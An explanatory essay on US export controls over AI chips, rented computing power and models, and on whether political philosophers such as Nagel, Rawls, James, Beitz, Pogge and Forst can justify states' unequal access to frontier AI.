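# Can unequal access to frontier AI among states be fairly justified?

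## How is access to frontier AI divided among states?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the means to build and run them. A few companies in the United States and China produce these models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the two countries account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, which leaves about a tenth for the other 190 or so states. The ninety per cent figure comes from an index that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in April 2026.

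The figure combines two countries in very different positions. The United States also decides how much advanced computing power China and dozens of other countries may buy or rent. It does this through export controls, which are laws that forbid the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons, or require a licence for it. This makes it the main controlling state, meaning one that can decide whether others get advanced chips, computing power or models. China has export controls of its own and could one day withhold its companies' models, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, but American rules already bind so many countries that most disputes about fairness concern those rules. An excluded state is one whose access a controlling state denies, caps or makes dependent on a licence. Iran and Brazil are both excluded states by this definition, though Iran has far less access.

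### Chips, rented computing power and finished models

Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, which specialised chips supply. A government that wants to ration AI does well to start with those chips, because they are physical objects that someone has to make, ship across a border and supply with electricity. Only a handful of companies can make the best ones, so a rule that binds those companies covers nearly the whole supply. Frontier developers also need so many chips that the data centres housing them are hard to hide. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the American rules of January 2025, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich described developers working from ever larger data centres, most of them in the United States.

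Software is much harder to control than chips. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recall how the knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and open-source programs, until Washington had dismantled most of the restrictions by 2000. Chips can't be sent electronically, but people can smuggle them, and chip controls remain vulnerable to diversion, the transfer of a controlled item to an unauthorised user or use.

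A company can also use chips without owning them. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes "remote access" as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, used to advise that this service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Chinese companies took advantage of this. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, named ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. Renting leaves the customer more exposed than buying, because a provider can quickly cut off access, while a chip keeps working after it is delivered.

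The finished model is the remaining point of control. Most people use frontier models through the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off access, or a government can make it do so, as the United States did in June 2026 with two models from the American company Anthropic. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, and neither the developer nor a government can later recall the copies.

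Restrictions on buying chips, renting computing power and using models each take away something different. A state without chips can't build and run AI under its own control. If its companies can still rent computing power, they can build AI, but only for as long as a foreign operator and a foreign government allow it. If they can neither buy chips nor rent computing power, the state's hospitals and banks may still use American models every day. A state with chips but no access to American models can run open-weight ones. A complaint that a state is "denied access to AI" therefore can't be judged until someone specifies which kind of access a rule withholds.

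### From the first chip controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They covered the chips, the machines for making chips, and supercomputers. They also restricted what Americans anywhere could do to help with such work. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes the main targets as China and Macau.

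A year later the Bureau widened the controls after seeing Chinese buyers obtain restricted items through third countries. It changed the technical test for an advanced chip to cover less powerful ones, and it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Suppliers also could no longer ship to any third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the 2023 text did not expressly state whether renting computing power to such a company counted.

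The most ambitious scheme came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted all countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. All other countries fell into a middle group. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) pointed out that this group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. The firm compared the scheme to Allied rationing in the First World War.

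The AI Diffusion Rule capped each middle-group country's supply of AI chips at the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s for the years 2025 to 2027, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per company per year, needed no licence. Trusted cloud companies could build beyond the cap only if they placed no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The rule also introduced the first export controls on the parameters of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

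Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records the instruction to enforcement officials. The rule remained on the books for eighteen months until the Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026, noting that it "has never been enforced". Some accounts, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, date the rescission to May 2025, confusing the announcement with the legal act.

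The Diffusion Rule's caps were never in force, and no country was ever constrained by its 50,000-chip limit, though several critics of American policy write as if the caps had applied. The rule is still useful evidence as a published plan, because it shows more openly than any other document how a controlling state would divide the world's compute by a general formula.

### What the rule of November 2026 requires

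By the mid-2020s Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* connects this gap to a surge of chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where operators built data centres and sold the computing power to customers in China. At the start of 2025, Patel estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide in early 2024. Much of it served Chinese companies, so the amount of capacity located in a country is a poor guide to how much that country controls.

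The US Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule on remote access to American "super intelligence technology" is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, press release, 15 November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was officially published (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

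Whether a supplier needs a licence depends first on the destination. Licences were already necessary for around 40 countries. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of diversion risk, bringing the total to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). For these five, there is a large exemption. The supplier needs no licence if the final recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier reports such deliveries to the Bureau each month. A supplier can therefore deliver to an American cloud company in Malaysia without the licence it would need for a Malaysian company there.

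The supplier must then check the data centre's customers, wherever the data centre is. It needs a licence if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to Haiti, Lebanon and South Sudan. The Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese, and the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a data centre refuses to give enough information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know unless it resolves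 the doubt. American-owned data centres are not exempt from this part of the rule.

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and the aggregate is the sum over all the chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated the old national cap of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which is enough to convert the new figure:

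790,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch put the threshold of 12 million TPP at about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale considers the threshold notably low and observes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* puts that older allowance at 26,900,000 TPP per end user per year. The two limits are only loosely comparable, because the older one applied to chips shipped to buyers outside the arms-embargoed countries, whereas the new one applies to computing power rented to companies from those countries. A fixed threshold also covers fewer chips as each chip gets faster.

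If the data centre starts renting computing power above the threshold to a company from an arms-embargoed country after the servers are delivered, American law treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, no matter who shipped the servers. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The one exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the programs that rank products or posts for online shops and social media. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power for these systems as long as the supplier files the details with the Bureau.

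For buying advanced chips outright, the position since 19 November, on the summaries by Katten and by A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), looks like this:

| Destination | Licence for advanced chips? | How the Bureau reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| Countries on none of the lists, including most of Europe | No | Not applicable |
| Listed countries, mainly in the Middle East and Central Asia, that are not under an arms embargo | Yes | Presumption of approval |
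| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for US-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review of some weaker chips for China and Macau |

Singapore and Brazil now formally face a stricter standard of review than most of the countries that Washington added in 2023. A Chinese company that wants top chips faces a presumption of denial if it buys them, but a case-by-case review if it rents a large number of them abroad. The Secretary of Commerce may add more countries to the list, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or a downgrade of their export status.

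The Bureau's legal authority over remote access is unsettled. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had earlier pressed for a statute granting it this authority, apparently because it believed it had none. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law. The Bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule covered some of this renting all along, a position Morrison Foerster finds contestable.

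### How American law follows a chip made abroad

Many of these chips never enter the United States, so an ordinary export control, which applies to goods leaving the country, would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology.

American export law can apply to a chip that is made abroad and used abroad. For example, engineers in California might design a chip with American software, a foundry in Taiwan might manufacture it on a production line that includes American machines, and another plant in Asia might package it with its memory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the chip is subject to American export law as soon as it is made, because it is the product of American technology. A Taiwanese company then builds the chip into a server. Foreign goods with only a small share of American parts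 are often exempt from American controls, but this server is not, because a foreign-made chip that falls under the rule stays under it inside a foreign-made board or server (National Law Review, 2026). The server goes to a data centre in Norway, a destination that requires no licence. If the Norwegian operator later wants to rent a thousand such chips to a company from Shanghai, it has to ask the Bureau in Washington for permission, although neither company is American and the hardware came from Taiwan.

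The Bureau of Industry and Security has built up this power in steps. It created new foreign direct product rules for chips in October 2022 and added others in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). The Diffusion Rule then made the rule for advanced chips apply worldwide, and the Bureau kept that scope when it rescinded most of the rest. This may be the most important detail of the law for questions of fairness, because the American controls go beyond declining to sell American goods and also stop foreign companies from trading with each other.

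### What a charge of unfairness can mean

People who call these rules unfair, and people who defend them, often argue past each other because the word covers several complaints.

A rule can be justified on balance and still be unfair. A health authority may be right to quarantine a whole ship, but the healthy passengers then bear a burden they did nothing to bring about. The authority owes them decent food, early release once tests clear them, and perhaps lost wages. Suppose that the licence requirement for Malaysia does prevent dangerous diversion of chips. A Malaysian university that has never passed a chip to anyone must still wait for its licence. The danger of diversion is a reason to keep the rule, but it doesn't answer the university's complaint that the rule is unfair. That complaint isn't enough to show that the rule should go, though the government that made the rule may owe the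 university a quicker procedure or some other relief. A rule can also be fair without being justified. A worldwide ban on advanced chips that bound the United States as tightly as everyone else would be even-handed, but possibly very wasteful.

Complaints about outcomes are also separate from complaints about procedure. A careful procedure could still leave Brazil with far less compute than it wants, while a private bargain between two governments could give a country plenty on terms its neighbours never learn. A complaint about outcomes concerns who gets how much. The Diffusion Rule offered every middle-group country the same cap, so India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have had the same ration as Portugal, with some ten million. Whether that is equal treatment depends on whether one counts states or people. Carnegie's analysts expected India to hit the cap quickly and most other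 countries to manage within it. A complaint about procedure concerns whether the controlling state publishes its criteria, treats like cases alike, and hears those affected before it acts. The November rule has a mixed record on procedure. The Bureau named what it will weigh for the five new countries, chiefly the strength of their own export controls and their cooperation with Washington. It invited public comments, but only after the rule was in force. *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* notes that the Bureau promised case-by-case review for data-centre licences but left the factors open.

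It also matters whether a rule wrongs states or people. States have claims, above all to equal standing and to some say over what happens on their territory. People have claims to health, income and safety, whatever their government is like. The exemption for American-headquartered companies shows that a rule can affect these two kinds of claim very differently. Residents of Kuala Lumpur may get the same AI services at the same price from an American-owned data centre as from a Malaysian one, so the rule does them little harm as users. It harms Malaysian companies and the Malaysian government, which no longer decides who builds data centres at scale in its own country.

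A software company based in Port-au-Prince falls under the headquarters test because Haiti is on the list of arms-embargoed countries, regardless of what the company's owners have done. A government that represses its citizens may have a weak claim to advanced chips, but those citizens still have as strong a claim as anyone to the benefits of AI. Shipping chips to that government could make things worse for the people on whose behalf it complains.

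## Is any state owed access to another state's AI?

A defender of export controls can argue, without appealing to security, that no state is owed access to another state's AI. On this view, American companies designed the chips and trained the models, so a foreign state that goes without them has lost nothing that belonged to it, and it is free to build its own.

Thomas Nagel gave this answer a philosophical basis in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, summarises Nagel's position as the view that the demands of socioeconomic justice apply only among people under the authority of the same political institutions. The reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), is that a state forces its citizens to obey laws that largely settle who gets what, and does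 so in their name, so it owes them a justification for the resulting inequalities. No authority rules Americans and Malaysians together in this way, so Nagel concludes that the distribution between them is neither just nor unjust. Humanitarian duties remain, such as preventing starvation and murder. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* points out that these duties end once people can meet their basic needs, regardless of how much more others have.

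John Rawls thought societies owe one another only limited help. Within a country he defended the difference principle, which permits inequalities in income and other basic goods only if they benefit the worst-off group, but in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he declined to apply it between countries. He thought that representatives choosing principles for international relations, without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people was, would agree to keep treaties, respect human rights and stay out of each other's affairs. They would also accept a duty to assist "burdened societies", which lack the means or the political traditions to sustain decent institutions. That duty ends once a society can run its own affairs decently, however far ahead the others pull. Brazil and Malaysia, which came under the licence requirement for advanced chips in November 2026, are presumably past that point.

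Rawls held that inequality between peoples is unjust when it has unjust effects on their relations, which would include leaving one people unable to negotiate treaties as an equal. He thought this unlikely among well-run states, but he was thinking of differences in wealth. Dependence on AI could do more damage. A government whose tax office, banks and army all run on a foreign model would be in a weak position to negotiate fishing rights with a state that can switch the model off.

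The view that states owe each other no AI also doesn't fully support export controls, because the chipmaker is usually willing to sell and the government forbids the sale. Libertarians such as Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan reject any duty to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but they start from the freedom to own and trade property, which an export ban restricts for both seller and buyer. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States even blocks sales between two foreign companies. Nagel's argument shows at most that foreigners can't demand an equal share. It doesn't show that a government may stop other people from trading, which several of his critics would say is itself coercion.

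### Claims from trade and interdependence

James (2012), in *Fairness in Practice*, makes an argument about trade in general that others have since extended to AI. He starts from the premise that countries relying on common markets take part in a cooperative practice meant to raise all their national incomes. He adds that these countries create the gains together, have equal standing and a similar interest in gaining more, and have no prior claim to a larger share. He concludes that they should divide the gains equally, unless the larger shares go to poor countries.

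On this account, a country's gain from trade is the difference between its income with trade and its income without it. *Egalitarian Trade Justice*, a philosophical article on James's theory, illustrates the principle with four countries, two poor and two rich, that together gain 12 units from trade. If each receives 3, James's principle seems to be satisfied, but the article argues that his own premises favour giving 4 to each poor country and 2 to each rich one. Either way, the poor countries have a claim to income, and access to any particular product matters only as a means to that income.

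James does defend access in the case of patents. According to a review of *Fairness in Practice*, he argues that strict international patent rules are unfair to developing countries, which need to use other people's ideas to get their fair share of the gains. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*, an essay on restrictions on AI infrastructure, extends this argument to chips, models and cloud services. Patent rules that are fair among rich countries can put poor ones at an unfair disadvantage, and the essay claims that AI restrictions aimed at China can do the same.

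The comparison with patents fits models better than chips. A factory in Dhaka can use a patented method without taking it away from anyone, and a developer can likewise copy a model's parameters at almost no cost. But a chip installed in Dhaka is unavailable in Texas, so an argument for sharing ideas doesn't automatically extend to scarce hardware. A copied model is still of little use without hardware to run it.

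James also adjusts each country's share for its "national endowments", meaning features such as population and natural resources that affect its gains but don't come from trade. A defender of export controls might count the American lead in AI as an endowment, and the part that comes from American universities may be one. But the chips come from Taiwanese factories, and worldwide sales helped to pay for their design. Trade created that part of the lead, so on James's terms it belongs to the gains that countries should share.

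James's argument still does not establish a right to chips. The United States could refuse Indonesia advanced chips and make up the lost income by lowering tariffs on Indonesian clothing. James could object only if AI became so necessary for earning a living in world markets that no other concession could replace it. The argument also offers little to a country that barely trades. Risse and Wollner, in *Critical notice of Aaron James*, criticise approaches to justice that focus only on trade. AI illustrates the problem, because a country almost cut off from world markets may need a medical model more than any of its neighbours.

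James starts from the claims of states, which is unusual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* notes that theories of global justice are primarily concerned with individuals, though they typically conclude that states have duties too. Charles Beitz starts from individuals by extending Rawls's domestic theory, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Beitz argues that such principles apply wherever people belong to one scheme of social cooperation, and that economic and political interdependence has turned the world into such a scheme. The people choosing must therefore not know their nationality either, and they would adopt the difference principle for the whole world. An inequality in access to AI would then be just only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

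Beitz's standard is demanding, but it doesn't require equal access. If concentrating compute in a few countries produced cheap medicines for the poorest people sooner than spreading it out would, Beitz would have to prefer concentration. A chip rule that benefited every American but left the poorest Malawians worse off than a workable alternative would fail his test.

The Cairo Review essay takes up Beitz's argument by comparing AI infrastructure to energy, water and trade routes, which every country needs to take part in the world economy. It adds that AI tends towards natural monopoly. Developing GPT-4, a 2023 model, cost over $100 million, while serving one more user cost very little, so latecomers struggle to compete. The comparison with water has a weakness, because a common argument for sharing natural resources is that nobody made them, whereas AI chips are manufactured. Beitz's argument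 survives this objection because it depends on cooperation, not on where a resource came from.

Brian Barry objected that trade, however extensive, doesn't create the kind of cooperation that gives rise to duties of fairness. He pointed out that prehistoric peoples traded pottery and weapons without forming a common enterprise, and added, "No more did the spice trade unite East and West." The AI industry is more tightly organised than the spice trade was, because a single chip may pass through several countries under one set of American rules. Barry's objection therefore has little force for Taiwan, which makes the chips, but more for Chad, which at most buys the finished service.

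### Claims from harm and need

Thomas Pogge argues from the right not to be harmed, which nearly everyone accepts. He adds that rich countries shape and impose the rules of the world economy, that these rules foreseeably keep many people in severe poverty, and that feasible alternatives would not. One of his examples is the rule that whoever controls a territory may sell its resources and borrow in its name, which rewards people for seizing power. He concludes that rich countries are violating the rights of the poor and must reform the rules. Rajczi's *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* takes up Pogge's suggestion that even people who recognise almost no positive duty to help the foreign poor may still owe them a good deal.

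Critics disagree with Pogge about the baseline for measuring harm. Mathias Risse compares the present with a world in which rich and poor countries had no dealings. He notes that most people throughout history were desperately poor, so contact may well have made the poor richer. Alan Patten argues that Pogge measures harm against ideal justice, and that failing to bring about ideal justice is different from causing poverty. Pogge replies that his baseline is a reasonable alternative set of rules that would avoid the worst deprivation.

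Whether denying a country AI harms it often depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. A country that has never had frontier AI is no worse off than before when the United States refuses it access, so it can claim harm only by showing that better rules were feasible. But if its hospitals had scrapped their old systems, rebuilt their work around an American model and then lost the model overnight, they would be worse off than if they had never adopted it. Pogge's argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden withdrawal of access than against an initial refusal.

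The capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum starts from what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and holds that justice requires a minimum level of each for everyone. Sen objects to a fixed list and wants the public to decide what belongs on the list in each context. Both stress that people differ in what they can do with the same resource. Nussbaum also gives prosperous countries and multinational companies a responsibility to promote these capabilities abroad. On this view, if people in a poor country can't reach the minimum without some AI service, those able to supply it at reasonable cost should do so.

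*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) applies this approach to AI. Sahebi and Formosa argue that the industry exerts "downward pressure" on capabilities in low- and middle-income countries, through polluting mines, traumatic data work, surveillance and models that work badly in local languages. They also expect these countries to miss out on many benefits, citing a 2017 PwC forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with the largest gains in North America and China. The language tests they rely on are from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then.

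Sahebi and Formosa chose the clearest cases of injustice, so their evidence can't show that AI leaves poor countries worse off overall. They also admit that the minimum for each capability is hard to specify. This matters for a claim to access because without a minimum, nobody can say which AI services people need. People probably need a tool that catches tuberculosis early, but probably not a slightly better coding assistant, even if lacking one reduces a country's growth.

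### The claim from contribution

Excluded states can also argue that people who help to make a product have a claim to share in it, and that people in many of these states, not only Americans, helped to make frontier AI. Sahebi and Formosa supply most of the evidence. Nvidia's 2024 report lists 237 smelters and refiners, 37 of which obtained minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or a neighbouring country. The company's supply chain also includes tin from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where mining has damaged farms, forests and reefs. In Kenya, workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to make ChatGPT safer.

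The obvious reply is that the buyers paid. If payment settles the matter, people whose fishery was poisoned are owed compensation and workers paid unjustly low wages are owed higher ones, but neither group has a right to chips. James's theory weakens this reply, because if trading partners create gains jointly, a fair share may be larger than the market price, which partly reflects who could more easily walk away from the deal.

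The reply fails for text, since developers collected much of their training material from the internet without paying the people who wrote it. But basing claims on the volume of text would have odd results. More than half of online content is in English, so Britain and Australia would have stronger claims than Senegal. Speakers of languages with little text online would have the weakest claims because they contributed the least, even though they get the worst service and so have the greatest need.

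The miner and the data worker made the contribution, but chips delivered to their government might never benefit them. Leif Wenar argues that a country's natural resources belong to its people and that a regime selling them without the people's consent is stealing them. On his view, the Congolese government can't simply present the minerals as its own contribution. A claim based on colonial history is usually against the former ruler, which may not be able to meet it. Senegal's claim, for example, would be against France, which doesn't control the supply of advanced chips.

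Contribution therefore supports a claim to a share of the proceeds better than a claim to the technology. It also gives some support to objections to particular rules. Indonesia supplies tin for the chips, but its companies can now buy them only under licence. It can fairly ask why Washington gave no weight to its part in making the chips when drawing up the list.

### How much depends on domestic institutions

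Rawls believed that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. If he was right, access to foreign AI would make little difference to a badly governed country, and a well-governed one would prosper without it. The Cairo Review essay criticizes American policy but accepts that prosperity depends primarily on domestic institutions and that AI infrastructure is valuable mainly to countries able to use it well.

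Some of the research that Sahebi and Formosa cite supports this. One study found that poor data infrastructure was a major obstacle to adopting AI in Cambodia and Senegal. Other researchers point to countries without reliable electricity or internet access. Advanced chips would do little for a clinic that loses power every afternoon.

Joshua Cohen's criticism of Pogge supports a more cautious conclusion. Development economists attribute poverty to geography, natural resources and political culture as well as to global rules, and they disagree about how much each matters. Even if domestic institutions matter most, access to AI can still matter a good deal. Outsiders also helped create some of those institutions, since colonial powers often set up governments designed to extract wealth, and local elites kept them after independence.

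The reply that appeals to domestic institutions is also weakest where American chip controls have the most effect. Singapore has electricity, engineers and competent officials. For companies there and in Malaysia and Brazil, the need for a licence may well be the main obstacle. These countries have a good case under James's theory, because they could turn access into income, but a weak one under theories of basic need. The poorest countries have the strongest claims of need but a weak case under James's theory, and they may benefit more from cables or nurses than from chips.

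### Goods that lose their value when a rival has them too

An absolute good is useful whatever others have. A vaccine, for example, protects a child whether or not the children next door have it. Missiles are instead a relative good, valuable to a state only while it has more or better ones than its rivals.

The difference shows up when everyone gets more. Let x be the amount that one country has and y the amount that its rival has. The benefit of an absolute good depends on x alone, while the benefit of a relative good depends on x − y. If both countries receive an extra amount k, the benefit of the absolute good rises, but the relative good yields no more than before:

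(x + k) − (y + k) = x − y

The benefit of many uses of AI depends only partly on what AI others have. An accountant in Nairobi who works twice as fast with AI serves her local clients better, however fast accountants in London work. But if she competes for foreign clients with a London firm that now works four times as fast, she may lose business despite her own improvement. The same chip can support both kinds of work, so a rule on chips can't separate them.

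Duties to bring others up to a threshold, such as Nagel's humanitarian duties, suit absolute goods like medical treatment, whose value to one person doesn't depend on what others have. They are a poor guide to relative goods like weapons, because no amount is enough if a rival has more. The argument that an excluded state "has lost nothing" also fails for relative goods. A state becomes less secure when its rival acquires a weapon it lacks, even if it keeps everything it had. It therefore has grounds to demand restraint from the rival, though not necessarily a right to the same weapon.

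### One refusal for a medical model, one for a cyberattack model

Suppose a poor country with twenty million people and very few radiologists asks to buy an American model that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, and the United States refuses. A year later, the country asks for a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and the United States refuses again. The theories support different claims in the two cases.

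| Theory | Tuberculosis model | Cyberattack model | What the country can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel | Help for patients who would otherwise die, but no equal share | No claim | Benefits only |
| Rawls | Assistance until the country can sustain decent institutions, perhaps through training instead of a model | No claim to the weapon, but an objection if the other side's monopoly destroys equal standing | Benefits and know-how |
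| James | A claim if the refusal costs the country its fair share of trade gains | No claim, since break-ins produce no joint gains | Income or access, whichever secures the fair share |
| Beitz | A strong claim if supplying the model helps the world's worst-off | No claim if wider supply makes the worst-off less safe | Whatever arrangement serves the worst-off |
| Pogge | A claim if avoidable rules foreseeably cause the deaths | No claim to attack others, but a claim not to suffer attacks | Reform of the harmful rules |
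| Nussbaum and Sen | A strong claim, including the nurses and electricity that make the model useful | No claim to attack, but a claim to safe hospitals and water | The human capability, by whatever means |

None of these theories gives the country a direct right to possess the tuberculosis model. An American company could run the model on its own servers, use it to read the country's X-rays and return the results. If the service were affordable and reliable, the patients would have what Nussbaum and Sen consider important. On Rawls's view, the country might need more than results, because a health service that never learns to work with such tools may stay dependent on help.

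The reliability of access matters a great deal. Neo-republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. A country whose tuberculosis programme depends on a foreign government's goodwill is in a similar position. On this view, it has a claim either to run its own copy of the model or to a guarantee that the supplier can't revoke at will. This is the strongest case for access to the technology itself, and it applies most clearly to services that people can't safely do without.

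The cyberattack model is also useful for defense, because the weaknesses it finds can be repaired as well as exploited. Denying the country access leaves its hospitals exposed to anyone who has a similar model. The controlling state could run the model on the hospitals' software and send them the repairs, which would protect them without giving the country a weapon. But it would have a motive not to disclose weaknesses that its own intelligence services wanted to use, and the hospitals couldn't check whether it had disclosed everything it found.

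## Who has to justify unequal access, and before whom?

Philosophers disagree about what states owe one another, and much of the evidence about AI chips is disputed or secret, so many arguments about access will end without a clear winner. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of justification, the duty to give adequate reasons or lose the argument. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a criminal court acquits the defendant because the prosecutor bears the burden, while a drug regulator keeps a new medicine off the market because the manufacturer bears it.

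Suppose a Brazilian company orders 2,000 advanced AI chips for a data centre in Fortaleza. A Californian company designed the chips, and a Taiwanese foundry made them. A Taiwanese manufacturer has bought them, built them into servers and now wants to sell the servers. Neither the Taiwanese nor the Brazilian government objects. The sale still needs a US licence because, as Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) explains, the rule of November 2026 also covers servers made abroad with American technology. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security refuses the licence, who must justify the refusal, and to whom?

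### Four presumptions, one blocked sale

An owner who declines to sell normally owes nobody an explanation. If the Californian designer had turned down the order because it preferred a customer in Texas, the Brazilian company would have to show a special claim, such as a signed contract. People who say that America needn't share "its" technology rely on this presumption. In the Fortaleza case, however, every owner wants to sell. The presumption helps Washington only if the chips still belong to the American nation, with the government as its agent. That is hard to maintain when a Taiwanese company has paid for the hardware.

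The philosopher Isaiah Berlin instead started from equality, holding in his essay "Equality" (1956) that only unequal shares need justification. Someone who divides a cake among ten guests has to explain the division only if the slices are unequal. On this presumption, the US government must explain why a company in Fortaleza needs a licence to receive chips when a company in Santiago de Chile doesn't, although the Chinese company Huawei runs cloud services in both Brazil and Chile. It must also explain why Amazon's subsidiary in São Paulo can receive the same chips without a licence. ABES, an association of about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, told Exame that this exemption may make competition unequal.

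Robert Nozick objected to arguments like Berlin's that goods already belong to the people who made or bought them, so there is no common supply to divide. This objection has force against a demand that Nvidia serve all customers equally, but less against a demand that a government treat them equally, because a government distributes permissions rather than its own chips. Still, equal treatment would guarantee Brazil little, since Washington could provide it by requiring licences for Chile and Amazon too.

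A third presumption favours freedom from coercion. In *Justice in a Globalized World* (2011), Laura Valentini counts an action as coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably places a significant constraint on someone's freedom, compared with the freedom they would have without it. She thinks principles of justice are meant to determine when such constraints are acceptable. Her argument, unlike Nagel's, extends across borders, because a government can constrain another country's citizens without ruling them.

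Rainer Forst derives a similar burden from what he calls the right to justification. In his view, anyone subject to a rule may demand reasons for it that are both reciprocal and general. Reasons are reciprocal if those who make the rule don't claim privileges they deny to others or assume that others share their interests. They are general if they leave out nobody affected. Keeping America ahead fails as a reason for refusing the Brazilian company, because Brazilians have no particular cause to want that. An acceptable reason could be that the refusal keeps a dangerous weapon from people who would use it on either country. Forst requires only that Brazil receive a reason it couldn't reasonably reject, not that it consent.

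A precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on the applicant. For example, a laboratory that wants anthrax samples has to show that it can store them safely. American chip controls partly work this way. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes presumptions of denial and approval under which, if neither side proves its case, a company in Belarus is refused chips and a company in Kazakhstan gets them.

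The four presumptions lead to different results in the Fortaleza case when the evidence is inconclusive:

| Presumption | Who must give reasons | What happens to the sale |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's freedom to refuse | A buyer whom the owner turns down | It goes ahead, because the owner wants to sell |
| Equal treatment | The government that treats Brazil differently from Chile | Brazil gets the same rule as Chile, lenient or strict |
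| Freedom from coercion | The government that stops the sale | It goes ahead |
| Precaution | The buyer and the seller | It stays blocked |

Precaution is the only argument that clearly supports Washington, and its strength depends largely on whether advanced chips in Brazil are more like anthrax or ordinary industrial goods. The applicant can't be required to settle that question, because a government could then call tractors dangerous and leave foreign farmers to prove otherwise. The fairest division of the burden of proof is probably that the controlling state must first justify placing the item and the destination under control, and the applicant must then show that its own order is safe.

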